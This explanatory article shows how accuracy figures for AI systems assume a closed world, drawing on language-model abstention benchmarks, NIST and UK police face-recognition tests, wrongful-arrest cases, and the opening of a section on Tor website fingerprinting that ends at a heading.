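# AI accuracy claims that assume a closed world

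## What an accuracy figure takes for granted

An AI system's accuracy is the share of test inputs for which it gives the right output. Developers use the figure to compare systems, and buyers and regulators use it to judge what a system is fit for. Suppose a company reports that its program for naming the person in a photograph is 98% accurate. The company's testers had to know the right name for each photograph, so they most likely used photographs of people the program already had on file. If so, the 98% measures how often the program correctly names people on file, and does not cover photographs of strangers.

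The *reference set* of an evaluation is the set of people, classes, sources, tasks or scenarios that every input is assumed to come from. For the photograph program, it is the people on file. An *outside input*, such as a stranger's photograph, comes from outside the reference set. A *closed-world result*, such as the company's 98%, comes from a test that uses only inputs known to belong to the reference set. An *open-world result* comes from a test whose inputs may lie outside it.

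### The closed-world assumption

The phrase "closed world" comes from database logic. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) considers how a program should answer a question when its database neither contains nor implies the relevant fact. Under the closed-world assumption, the program treats any fact it cannot prove from the database as false, while under the open-world assumption it treats that fact as unknown. In Reiter's example, a user who finds no entry in an airline database for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

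In a smaller example of Reiter's, a table lists which students each of four teachers, a, b, c and d, teaches. Only a and b have an entry for student B. Under the closed-world assumption, c and d do not teach B. Under the open-world assumption, the program cannot name anyone who does not teach B, since a missing entry for c might only mean that nobody recorded it. The closed reading saves a lot of work, because false statements usually far outnumber true ones and nobody has to enter them. But as Reiter put it, it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". Reiter thought that most applications warranted this, and that seems right for an airline, which decides for itself what flights it runs. Imielinski (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, considered the two readings equally reasonable and credited the paper with making hidden assumptions about databases explicit.

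Reiter's later paper, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981), lists a separate "domain closure" assumption that matches the photograph test even more closely. Under this assumption, the individuals in the database are all the individuals that exist, and a test that uses only people on file treats the world in the same way. Denzler, Rodner and colleagues applied Reiter's term "closed world" to image recognition in *Beyond the closed-world assumption* (2013), where a classifier gives each test image the most plausible label from a fixed set. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues observed in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013) that almost all computer vision experiments had tested programs only on classes known at training time. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), Valdenegro-Toro gives students the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, for which no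 other class exists.

The closed-world assumption is riskier in testing classifiers than in databases. A database with no record of a stranger returns "no", which may well be right, but a classifier that has to choose from its list returns someone else's name, which is certainly wrong.

A missing entry justifies a "no" only if the record is complete, and AI systems do not always respect this distinction, even with explicit instructions. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested language models on 320 short cases. In one, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval, and the record confirms the tests but doesn't mention approval. If the record of approvals is complete, the service has no approval; otherwise, nobody can tell. The benchmark posed each case under three stated rules, which treated missing facts as unknown, as false, or as false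 only for the kinds of fact that the prompt listed as complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, answered 93.61% of all the questions correctly, but in the 192 cases where the rule could change the answer, it got all three versions right only 77.43% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, managed 99.31%, so the questions were clear enough. A crude fixed strategy that never got all three versions right in any of those 192 cases still answered 90% of all the questions correctly.

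### Three conditions behind one number

The claim "98% accurate" holds only under three conditions. The right answer must be on the list the system chooses from. The inputs in use must arise in the same way as the test inputs. And the task pool, the fixed collection of tasks testers use to score a model's capability, must contain everything that matters to the person relying on the score.

An accuracy figure takes for granted that the right answer is among those the program can give. *Large Scale Open Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, 2023) points to programs that read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy "when presented with a digit". Given a letter, such a program may still return a digit. ImageNet, the best-known image-recognition contest, trained and tested programs on the same 1,000 classes, while WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy, has more than 100,000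 concepts.

Multiple-choice tests of language models also guarantee that one of the listed options is right, and researchers can remove that guarantee by deleting the right option. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, did this to 1,118 mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid, and deducted a point for a wrong choice. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, had scored 98.3% on the ordinary questions. With the right option gone, it abstained 88.4% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer. On a set of 340 questions from many subjects, the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 94.0% on the ordinary version but abstained only 53.5% of the time on the altered one.

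Models chose invalid options even on questions they had previously answered correctly. Kim and Jung kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in every repeated run, and GPT-5 still chose an invalid option on 10.2% of its mathematics questions, and GPT-5-mini on 42.2% of its mixed ones. The size of the penalty made little difference, but the wording of the instruction made more. On mathematics, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option 23.5% of the time when the prompt included only the penalty, and 12.8% when it also included a statement that there might be no valid option.

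Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, found a larger failure with another format. They pooled the options of five questions about one passage, deleted two of the right answers, and allowed "none" as a reply. Of eight open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), seven still chose an option for 87 to 100% of the questions that no longer had a right answer. The models had to respond directly, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they may do better in ordinary use. Printing "none of these" beside every question helped all eleven models compared, but ten of them also declined more questions that did have an answer. A model's readiness to decline therefore depends partly on the test format.

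**Inputs in use arise the same way the test inputs did.** Even if everyone who passes the camera is on file, the 98% figure may not hold, for instance if the testers used passport photographs and the camera works at night. *Distribution shift* is a difference between how the test inputs were drawn and how inputs arise in use. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes shifts in the inputs themselves (a model trained on photographs of dogs receives drawings of dogs), shifts in how labels relate to inputs (a cough meant something different during the COVID-19 pandemic), and shifts in what a label means from one time or place to another.

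An average score is a statement about probability, and it applies to new inputs only if something connects them to the tested ones. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that anyone who makes a performance claim must justify that connection, and that a benchmark average can't otherwise be defended as a guarantee. They think the connection is hardest to justify for open-ended chatbot conversations, where what a user types next depends on the user, the model's last reply and the interface. Writing down a probability distribution over conversations doesn't show that real ones will follow it. They allow that a defensible model of the inputs may exist for a bounded workflow, such as handling one kind of form in one office.

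**The task pool contains everything that matters.** This condition applies to claims about what a model can do in general, because a tester has to pick some tasks and leave out others. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) explains why the resulting score can be too high or too low. Any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to optimise for, so a model can excel on the test without having the wider skill. A capable model may also fail a task because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, and large automated tests rarely have the budget to find out what it could do with more time and a little help. When the researchers had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, it needed only one avoidable human intervention. The paper uses "open-world evaluation" to mean testing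 on long, messy, real tasks like this one, not on inputs from outside a reference set.

Untested tasks are a further problem. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns against treating the absence of a published score as the absence of a capability, and applies the warning to gaps in its own survey. Treating a missing score this way applies Reiter's closed-world assumption to a list of test results that may be incomplete. Results also depend on how testers prompt and equip a model, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits this information is only a claim about a testing configuration.

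When the right answer is missing from the list, or when inputs in use differ from those in the test, the published score is usually too high. Tests tend to guarantee an answer and to use cleaner material than is found in practice, though the inputs in use may sometimes be easier. An incomplete task pool can also make a model look better than it is, but it can hide something the model is able to do as well. A customer would hardly mind a hidden capability, but it is a serious problem for someone making an *inability claim*, a claim that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm.

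### How the share of outside inputs changes accuracy

The effect of outside inputs is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let *m* be the share of inputs that belong to the reference set, *A* the system's accuracy on those inputs, and *B* the share of outside inputs that it handles correctly. Every input is either inside or outside, so the probability of a correct result is the average of *A* and *B*, weighted by how often each kind of input turns up:

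P(correct) = *mA* + (1 − *m*)*B*

A closed-world test sets *m* to 1. The second term then disappears, and the test, however large and careful, reveals nothing about *B*.

For the photograph program, *A* is 0.98. If the program always has to name someone, it is wrong about every stranger, so *B* is 0 and its accuracy is 0.98 times *m*. Now suppose it has *rejection*, the option to answer "none of these". It will sometimes use this option on people who are on file, so let *A* fall to 0.95. If it correctly rejects 90% of strangers, *B* is 0.90.

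| Share of inputs in the reference set (*m*) | Must always name someone (*A* = 0.98, *B* = 0) | Can reject (*A* = 0.95, *B* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.8% | 90.5% |

On a closed-world test, the program without rejection scores three points higher than the program with rejection. The two are equally accurate when about 3.2% of inputs come from outside the closed world, and above that share the program with rejection is more accurate. A developer who chooses between them by closed-world accuracy alone will pick the program that does worse at almost every other share of outside inputs.

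The zeros in the *B* column are realistic. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) reports a test of an ordinary random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its accuracy was 100% on the classes it was trained on, but it identified none of the outside inputs as such, and its accuracy over the whole test was 35.01%. With *A* at 1 and *B* at 0, the formula reduces to *m*, so about 35% of the test inputs must have come from known classes.

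Researchers on open-set recognition, which deals with unknown classes, use the same sum under the name "normalized accuracy". *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) gives it with an adjustable weight, and *Class Information Guided Reconstruction for Automatic Modulation Open-Set Recognition* (2023) sets that weight to the proportion of known-class samples, which is *m*. The 2018 survey also warns about pooling all inputs into one accuracy figure. If outside inputs dominate a test, a system that rejects nearly everything gets a high score even if it classifies known inputs poorly. If *m* = 0.05, *A* = 0.2 and *B* = 0.99, overall accuracy is just over 95%, although the system gets four out of five known inputs wrong. An open-world result can therefore also mislead unless *A*, *B* and *m* are reported separately. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) notes that even in open-set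 recognition, the measure called simply "accuracy" counts only inputs from known classes.

Putting published numbers into the formula requires care. Taking *A* as 0.94 and *B* as 0.535 from Kim and Jung's results for GPT-5-mini on mixed subjects gives about 74% if half of all questions lack a right answer. That may be too high, because they measured the 94% on the ordinary test, before giving the model a reason to abstain, and its accuracy might be lower with that option. *B* also depends on which outside inputs turn up. Valdenegro-Toro notes that inputs close to the training data are harder to detect than those far from it, so a program that rejects photographs of furniture may still misidentify a customer's cousin. And *m* depends on where the system operates, so the developer often has no way of knowing it.

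### Thresholds, false positives, precision and recall

Systems usually use a score to decide whether to reject an input. The photograph program scores how closely a face resembles each face on file, and reports no match if every score falls below a *threshold*. Valdenegro-Toro writes the same rule with the scale reversed, so the system scores how foreign an input looks and rejects it if the score reaches a set value. With a stricter threshold, the system rejects more strangers but also more people who are on file, so in the formula *B* goes up and *A* goes down.

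Many systems only have to pick out one kind of input, and a single accuracy figure is a poor summary of how well they do it. Suppose 1,000 people pass a camera and a program has to flag the 200 who are on a list. The *base rate*, the share of real inputs that are the kind being looked for, is 20%. The program flags 230 people, of whom 180 are on the list and 50 are not.

- *Recall* is the share of the inputs being looked for that the system finds: 180 of 200, or 90%.
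- The *false-positive rate* is the share of all other inputs that the system nevertheless flags: 50 of 800, or 6.25%.
- *Precision* is the share of the system's positive answers that are right: 180 of 230, or about 78%.

The program's accuracy is 93%, since it is right about 180 people on the list and 750 others. A program that never flagged anyone would have an accuracy of 80% and a recall of zero. The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the 50 wrong flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people not on the list who were flagged, while precision is the share of flags that were right. A guard who has just received an alert needs to know the precision, which falls as the base rate falls, even when recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

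### When a conditional figure misleads

An accuracy figure that holds only under certain conditions is still useful where those conditions are met. If a firm's software reads a form field that accepts only digits, the 99% accuracy reported for digit readers is close to the figure the firm needs, provided its customers' handwriting resembles the handwriting in the test.

An accuracy figure without the condition can even be less useful than one with it. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) examines a medical prediction model that performed poorly in the standard check, a test on data from other hospitals. A hospital might well have rejected the model on those results. But when the researchers looked at outside patients who resembled those in the development data, the model remained reliable. The gap came largely from differences between the patient groups. The conditional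 result was therefore the relevant one for the hospitals that had supplied the development data and meant to use the model on similar patients.

An accurate figure misleads when someone reads it as a stronger claim than the measurement supports. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe an example from self-driving cars. California had companies report how often their test vehicles disengaged from automated driving, and the state agency described the reports as records of each company's activity. People who used them to rank the companies overlooked that the companies had chosen different vehicles, routes and conditions, so the ranking could have no basis even if the counts were accurate. Lin and colleagues conclude that the conditions under which a system was tested are "part of the claim itself" rather than a qualification to add afterwards.

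With accuracy figures, the stronger claim often comes from leaving out a qualifier. "98% accurate for people on file" becomes "98% accurate" in a headline or a sales brochure, and accuracy on the benchmark is taken for accuracy in general. By the formula, the true figure is lower than *A* by (1 − *m*)(*A* − *B*), so the omission does little harm if outside inputs are rare or if the system handles them nearly as well as the rest. At a staff entrance where 99% of faces are on file, the program that must always name someone loses about one point, and the brochure's figure is nearly right. At a railway station where one face in ten is on file, the program loses about 88 points.

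## Face searches when the person may not be in the database

A police force with a picture of an unknown suspect can search it against a database of photographs of people it has already identified, called the reference set. This is a one-to-many search, unlike the one-to-one comparison a phone makes when its owner unlocks it. Investigators usually can't tell beforehand whether the suspect is in the reference set, so they don't know whether their search is more like the staff entrance, where nearly everyone is on file, or the railway station, where hardly anyone is.

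### How a one-to-many search works

The software first finds the face in each database photograph and uses a neural network to turn it into a *template*, a list of numbers. Pictures of the same person should give more similar templates than pictures of different people. When an officer submits a new picture, called the *probe*, the software makes a template from it and compares it with each one in the database, producing a similarity score each time. It then ranks the people in the database by score and returns those at the top as *candidates*.

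Face recognition programs score similarity on different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a specialist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared how four programs scored two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A program from 2025 gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on its scale. A program from 2014 gave the pair a higher score, 0.562, but this counted as a failed match because about one in 500 pairs of different people score that high on its scale.

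The operator then decides how much of the list to review. One policy in Grother's talk is to review the top eight candidates whatever their scores. Another is to review only candidates who score above a threshold, set at 3.0 in his example. The best candidate scores 3.142 and the runner-up 2.998, so the second policy leaves one candidate. If the person in the probe were not in the database, the first policy would still return eight candidates, while the second might return none.

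### Investigation and identification

NIST tests companies' face-search programs on photographs that the developers never see. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) distinguish two modes of use. "Investigation" is meant for work such as naming a person in a crime-scene photograph. The threshold is zero, so every search returns candidates, even when the person is not in the database, and someone has to examine them. In "identification", the operator sets the threshold high enough that most searches for people outside the database return nothing, and staff examine only the searches that return a candidate. A gym might use this mode to admit members, or a licensing office to catch people applying for a second driving licence.

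Two error rates describe the results, and testers compute them over different searches:

- The *false-negative identification rate* covers only searches for people who are in the database. It is the share of those searches that fail to return the right person, either because the person ranks too low on the list or because the score is below the threshold.
- The *false-positive identification rate* covers only searches for people who are not in the database. It is the share of those searches that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold.

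In the accuracy formula, the first rate is the amount by which *A* falls short of 100%, and the second is the same for *B*. Grother and colleagues point out that a system that returns a fixed number of candidates has a false-positive identification rate of 100%, because it returns somebody even when the person is not in the database. The investigation mode is designed to work this way, and it leaves the human reviewer to do all the rejecting. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's guide to the NIST tests, states that the reviewer must reject all the candidates if the person is not in the database.

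Some searches take place in a closed world. Grother and colleagues give the examples of a cruise ship that has every passenger's face on file and of matching dental records after an air crash, but they consider such cases rare. Some people applying for a licence have never held one, and some people under arrest have never been arrested before, so they may not be in the database. NIST has therefore included searches for people outside the database in its tests since 2002.

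### What the NIST figures cover

In the 2021 tests, the best programs searched a database of 12 million people and failed to rank the right person first only about 0.1% of the time, provided that the person was there and the photographs were good. The programs missed many more people when they also had to reject strangers. With the threshold set so that one in a thousand searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false positive, the two best programs missed between 3 and 5% of the people who were. All the other leading programs that Grother and colleagues compared missed more than 8%.

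Results have improved a lot since then. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* puts the error rate of the Japanese company NEC at 0.07% on 12 million police mugshots in 2025. That would be an extraordinary result with a strict threshold, but a more modest advance on 2021 without one. NIST's main comparison does seem to use a threshold, since it reports misses with the false-positive identification rate fixed at three in a thousand, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*, an article on an earlier round. In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA announced that it had placed first in the 12-million mugshot test. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) also reported more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 program when searching border photographs against visa photographs.

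News reports often omit the condition that the person must be in the database. ID Tech, a trade publication, reported a false-negative identification rate of 0.15% for NEC, with false positives held to one in a thousand, and said NEC's systems "correctly identified individuals 99.85 percent of the time". The 99.85% applies only to individuals in the database. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that IDEMIA "correctly matched 99.88 percent of 12 million faces", but 12 million is the size of the database. In the 2021 version of the test, NIST ran about 155,000 searches for people in the database and about 331,000 for people outside it, and only the first group can produce a correct match.

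At the threshold that ID Tech quotes, omitting the results for people who aren't in the database hardly matters, because the system correctly returns no match for 99.9% of them. But when a police force runs the same program without a threshold, the program will return candidates for everyone who isn't in the database. It will still find nearly everyone who is, so the headline number won't change.

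In June 2026, Grother said that a face recognition search will succeed 100% of the time if the program is a recent and leading one, "there is a mate in the database" (another picture of the same person), the photograph on file is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image has few quality problems. In a database containing his own 2004 portrait and pictures of 12 million other people, ten programs ranked him first when they searched with later photographs of him, including one taken from the side.

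A poor image can make a program miss the right person, and it can also raise the score of the wrong one. The 2021 tests included pictures taken at self-service airport kiosks while people looked down at the screen, and even some of the more accurate programs failed on over 20% of these. Grother showed a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that scored highly against somebody else, and he warned against giving such images to a neural network. A blurred frame from a security camera may therefore be more likely than a good portrait to produce a convincing wrong match.

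### Why ranking well is not the same as rejecting well

Counting how often a search ranks the right person first doesn't measure how high that person scored. NIST (2019) found that in at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. A closed-world test counts such a search as a success. If the system discards candidates below a score threshold, the search becomes a miss. Without a threshold, the reviewer sees the right person but can't tell them from a wrong candidate by score. Grother and colleagues criticised academic benchmarks because many of them run only closed-world searches and count weak hits as much as strong ones.

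Günther, Cruz and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, questioned the usual remedy of adding a threshold to a good face-comparison program. They built a test from a public collection of news photographs that included two groups of people who were not enrolled in the database. One group had appeared in the system's training data but were not search targets, and the other had not appeared there at all. Applying a threshold to plain similarity scores did worse than a method that estimated the probability that a face belonged to each enrolled person, based on how close other people's faces came to that person's.

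In *Open-Set Biometrics*, Su, Kim and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to training. Standard training pulls pictures of the same person together and pushes pictures of different people apart, treating the two goals symmetrically. But a stranger who scores low against 11,999,999 people and high against one still produces a false match, so a low average score between different people isn't enough. Su and colleagues simulated searches for people missing from the database during training and penalised the highest wrong score in each search. This improved the rejection of strangers when recognising people by their face or their walk, and it also improved closed-world accuracy.

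Judging by the newer NIST figures, commercial developers appear to have since closed much of the gap, at least for mugshots. NEC's miss rate was 0.15% at the same false-positive rate at which the best programs of 2021 missed 3 to 5%, although the two tests may have used different photographs. A system can be accurate in both closed-world and open-world searches if its developers design and test it for both.

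### Tests of British police software

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, has tested two systems for the police and published both error rates at a range of thresholds. Its *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec program that searches Britain's Police National Database after a crime. The testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly adults from agencies for actors and extras, with teenage police cadets making up the rest. They added one custody-style photograph of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody images, then searched it using the volunteers' other pictures, including selfies and phone photographs. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches. For another 3,914, the testers had removed the volunteer's photograph, so the correct result was no match.

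Without a threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. The table shows its results when the testers applied one. The "true-positive identification rate" is the share of people in the database whom the search finds, or 100% minus the false-negative rate. The last column is calculated from these rates, assuming that one suspect in ten is in the database. It shows how often the right person is among the candidates when a search returns any.

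| Threshold | True-positive identification rate | False-positive identification rate | Right person returned, if 1 suspect in 10 is on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 46% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 25% |
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 10% |

From the top row of the table to the bottom, the true-positive rate rises by eight points while the value of a returned name falls by nine tenths. The one-in-ten share is invented, and the real share will vary with the crime and the database.

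The probe images in this test were also much better than a typical crime-scene image. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory cautions that scores change with image quality and that a police force may have to adjust its threshold to match.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tests a system that scans live street video and alerts officers when a passer-by resembles someone on a watchlist. The test used recorded video of 401 volunteers who had each walked past police cameras about ten times during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The testers ran the video through the Corsight program twice, first with a watchlist of about 180,000 images plus the volunteers' own photographs, and then without the volunteers' photographs.

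| Threshold | True-positive identification rate | False-positive identification rate, 180,000 images | False alerts | Expected false-positive rate, 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Real watchlists are much shorter than 180,000 images, and a stranger is less likely to resemble someone on a shorter list. The testers therefore divided the measured rate by ten to estimate the rate for 18,000 images, and by a hundred for 1,800. These projections need some caution because they rest on small numbers. With about 4,000 walks, a true rate of 1 in 1,300 on the full watchlist would produce no alerts in roughly one test out of twenty, even if every walk were independent. The walks were not independent,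 because the same people walked past repeatedly. The group averages at threshold 55 imply that one woman set off five of the seven false alerts.

An estimated 35,000 people passed the police cameras on Oxford Street on 14 July 2022. At threshold 55 and with 18,000 images on the watchlist, a false alert rate of 1 in 5,700 would produce about six false alerts in a crowd of that size. If ten people on the watchlist also walked past, the system would detect about nine of them, and two in five of its alerts would be wrong. With 1,800 images, it would probably produce one false alert or none.

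Both programs' false-positive identification rates differed between groups. The next table gives the rates by ethnicity and gender, at thresholds low enough for the differences to show.

| Group | Cognitec, 0.80 | Cognitec, 0.70 | Corsight, 45 (180,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 0.75% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 0.67% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 5.02% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 1.76% |
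| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 0.00% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 0.23% |

The volunteers included only 60 Black women and 51 Black men, so the exact rates are uncertain, but for both programs the differences between ethnic groups at lower thresholds are too large to be due to chance. In the Cognitec test, the rates of finding people who were in the database showed a different pattern across groups. At threshold 0.90, the program found 98% of these Asian volunteers, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. Corsight's true-positive rates did not differ significantly between groups at threshold 55, and they varied slightly more between deployments, from 84 to 93%.

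In a search after a crime, a false positive harms someone in the database who looks like the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly ranked first if the probe images had the same ethnic and gender mix as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but would be 9% of the people wrongly ranked first at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be 29%, although they made up 69% of arrests. Using a threshold increases this imbalance, but it also makes false matches rarer for every group.

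The laboratory judged Corsight equitable at threshold 55, partly because seven false alerts from three people were too few to reveal a difference. At threshold 50 with 18,000 images, it judged the system not equitable because the expected false alert rate for Black women was 0.27%, above the 0.1% limit suggested in British police guidance. With 1,800 images, the system passed at the same threshold.

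### Two arrests

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The teller refused, and he left. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that a detective ran a still from the bank's security camera through face-recognition software, which returned two different people. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska and whose old booking photograph was on file. The other was a man with a Facebook profile. According to the lawsuit Osorio later filed, the two men had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair. The lawsuit gives no reason why the detective chose Osorio.

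Police arrested Osorio, and he went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and on 6 November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective immunity at this stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case takes the plaintiff's account as true, so evidence at trial could still show that the detective did more than Osorio alleges.

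It is not known whether the man at the bank was in the database. If he was not, the correct result was an empty list, which a search without a threshold cannot return. If he was, the software may have ranked him too low, or he may have been the other candidate and the detective chose the wrong one. Osorio's arrest is therefore good evidence that a face search can lead police to an innocent man, but it cannot be counted as an example of a search for someone who was not in the database.

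The same uncertainty applies to the case of Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida. Someone had tried to lure a 12-year-old girl at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, some 300 miles from Dillon's home. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office compared surveillance images with its photographs. Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) reports that the facial recognition system returned a "93 percent match". Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, nine months after the incident.

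A "93 percent match" is a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man in the picture. That chance also depends on how often strangers score as high and on how likely the culprit was to be in the database. The scores for John Lennon show how little the number conveys on its own. In the Cognitec test, a threshold of 0.70 let through a false candidate in a third of searches for people who weren't in the database. It is not known whether the man at the McDonald's was in the database.

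Dillon's lawyers argue that the police already had evidence against the match. In ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), they allege that the officer who applied for the warrant left out the poor quality of the image, Dillon's denial and the differences between his appearance and the suspect's. A database of licence-plate sightings also indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived 300 miles away, which would have made regular visits hard.

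### A match as a lead

Police forces and vendors answer that a face match is only a lead. On this view, a search without a threshold is acceptable because it only suggests whom to investigate, and an investigator then confirms or eliminates each candidate by other means. The US Department of Justice likewise advises police to use candidates only as leads, never as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause (the legal standard for an arrest), and to review several top candidates before focusing on one. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a face search also does not establish probable cause by itself.

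This is a strong defence of the software. A tip that is right one time in ten can be very useful if checking it takes little effort and someone does check. The defence also fits how NIST tests the investigation mode, on the assumption that a human reviews every search.

It is a much weaker defence of what officers did. The Florence police had a rule that a match is only a lead, and Osorio alleges that the detective arrested him on the match alone. In Reno, Nevada, a man named Killinger is suing over another arrest. In his complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, he alleges that the arresting officer testified in January 2026 that such an arrest required corroboration and that there was none. If the complaint in Dillon's case is right, the police did some checking and then kept the results from the judge.

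People can also start to treat a lead as an identification as they pass it on. The ACLU (2026) describes how a bank investigator in Maryland looked into fraudulent withdrawals made in December 2019. He sent out an alert and received a reply that suggested a woman named Kimberlee Williams, based on face-recognition software. Someone then compared her arrest photographs with the bank's camera stills, and the investigator wrote to a police detective that this "resulted in the identification of Williams".

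The comparison in that memo adds little evidence beyond the software's match. The software picked Williams because her face resembled the one in the picture, so a person who looks at both should expect to see a resemblance whether or not she is guilty. The larger the database, the more the best wrong candidate is likely to resemble the person in the picture. Grother and colleagues note that human reviewers make recognition errors too, and that the software is not built to rule people out, since a low score may come from a poor picture as easily as from a different face. Useful corroboration has to come from something other than the face, such as the evidence of where Osorio was when the man presented the check.

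Judges can't enforce the rule if they don't know that police ran a search. In a murder case in Cleveland, police testified that their search had produced "multiple photos of multiple people", including the defendant. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police had concealed the search from the judge who approved a warrant for the defendant's home. The trial judge threw out the evidence found there, and prosecutors appealed. The ruling was about the warrant and did not establish that police had the wrong man.

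CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran, how many led to arrests, and how many innocent people took a plea or never learned that facial recognition had produced their name. Searches that an officer checked and dropped don't end in lawsuits, so the known cases over-represent officers who didn't check. They do show that a written rule is not enough to make human reviewers reject wrong matches when the software doesn't. A threshold would have returned fewer wrong names but missed some culprits who were in the database. In the Cognitec test that loss was small, since moving from no threshold to 0.85 lost about 2.5% of the people on file and removed 99.8% of the false candidate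 lists.

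## Identifying websites from encrypted Tor traffic

Researchers who study Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, try to work out which website a user is visiting, but the site may not be on their list. They often publish results from both a "closed-world" test, where every site visited is on the list, and an "open-world" test, where some are not, so the gap between the two is easier to see here than in most fields.

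Tor sends a user's traffic through three relays, computers run mostly by volunteers. The first relay, the guard, receives the user's internet address, and the last, the exit, receives the destination, but no relay receives both. Encryption hides the content, and Tor packs the data into cells of equal size. But the guard's operator, or the user's internet provider, can see when each cell passes and in which direction. This sequence of times and directions is called a *trace*, and it differs between sites because their images and scripts differ. In *website fingerprinting*, an attacker loads chosen pages many times through Tor, trains a classifier on the traces, and then applies it to somebody else's traffic.

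### Closed-world and open-world tests

The sites an attacker wants to detect are called *monitored* sites and form the reference set. An open-world test adds visits to unmonitored sites, which the classifier has to reject. Attackers usually train it to do this by adding an "unmonitored" class with examples from a sample of other sites.

In *Deep Fingerprinting*, Sirinam, Imani and colleagues (2018) adapted a type of neural network used for recognising images. In a closed world of 95 sites, with 1,000 traces of each, their classifier reached 98.3% accuracy, the highest figure for Tor at the time. They also ran an open-world test, because no attacker can collect traces of every site a user might visit. The classifier flagged 95.7% of 9,500 visits to monitored sites and 0.7% of 20,000 visits to unmonitored sites that had not appeared in training.

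Including websites outside the attacker's monitored list seems to have reduced accuracy very little. But the test had only about two visits to unmonitored sites for every visit to a monitored one, and few real users are likely to visit monitored sites that often.

### How precision depends on the base rate

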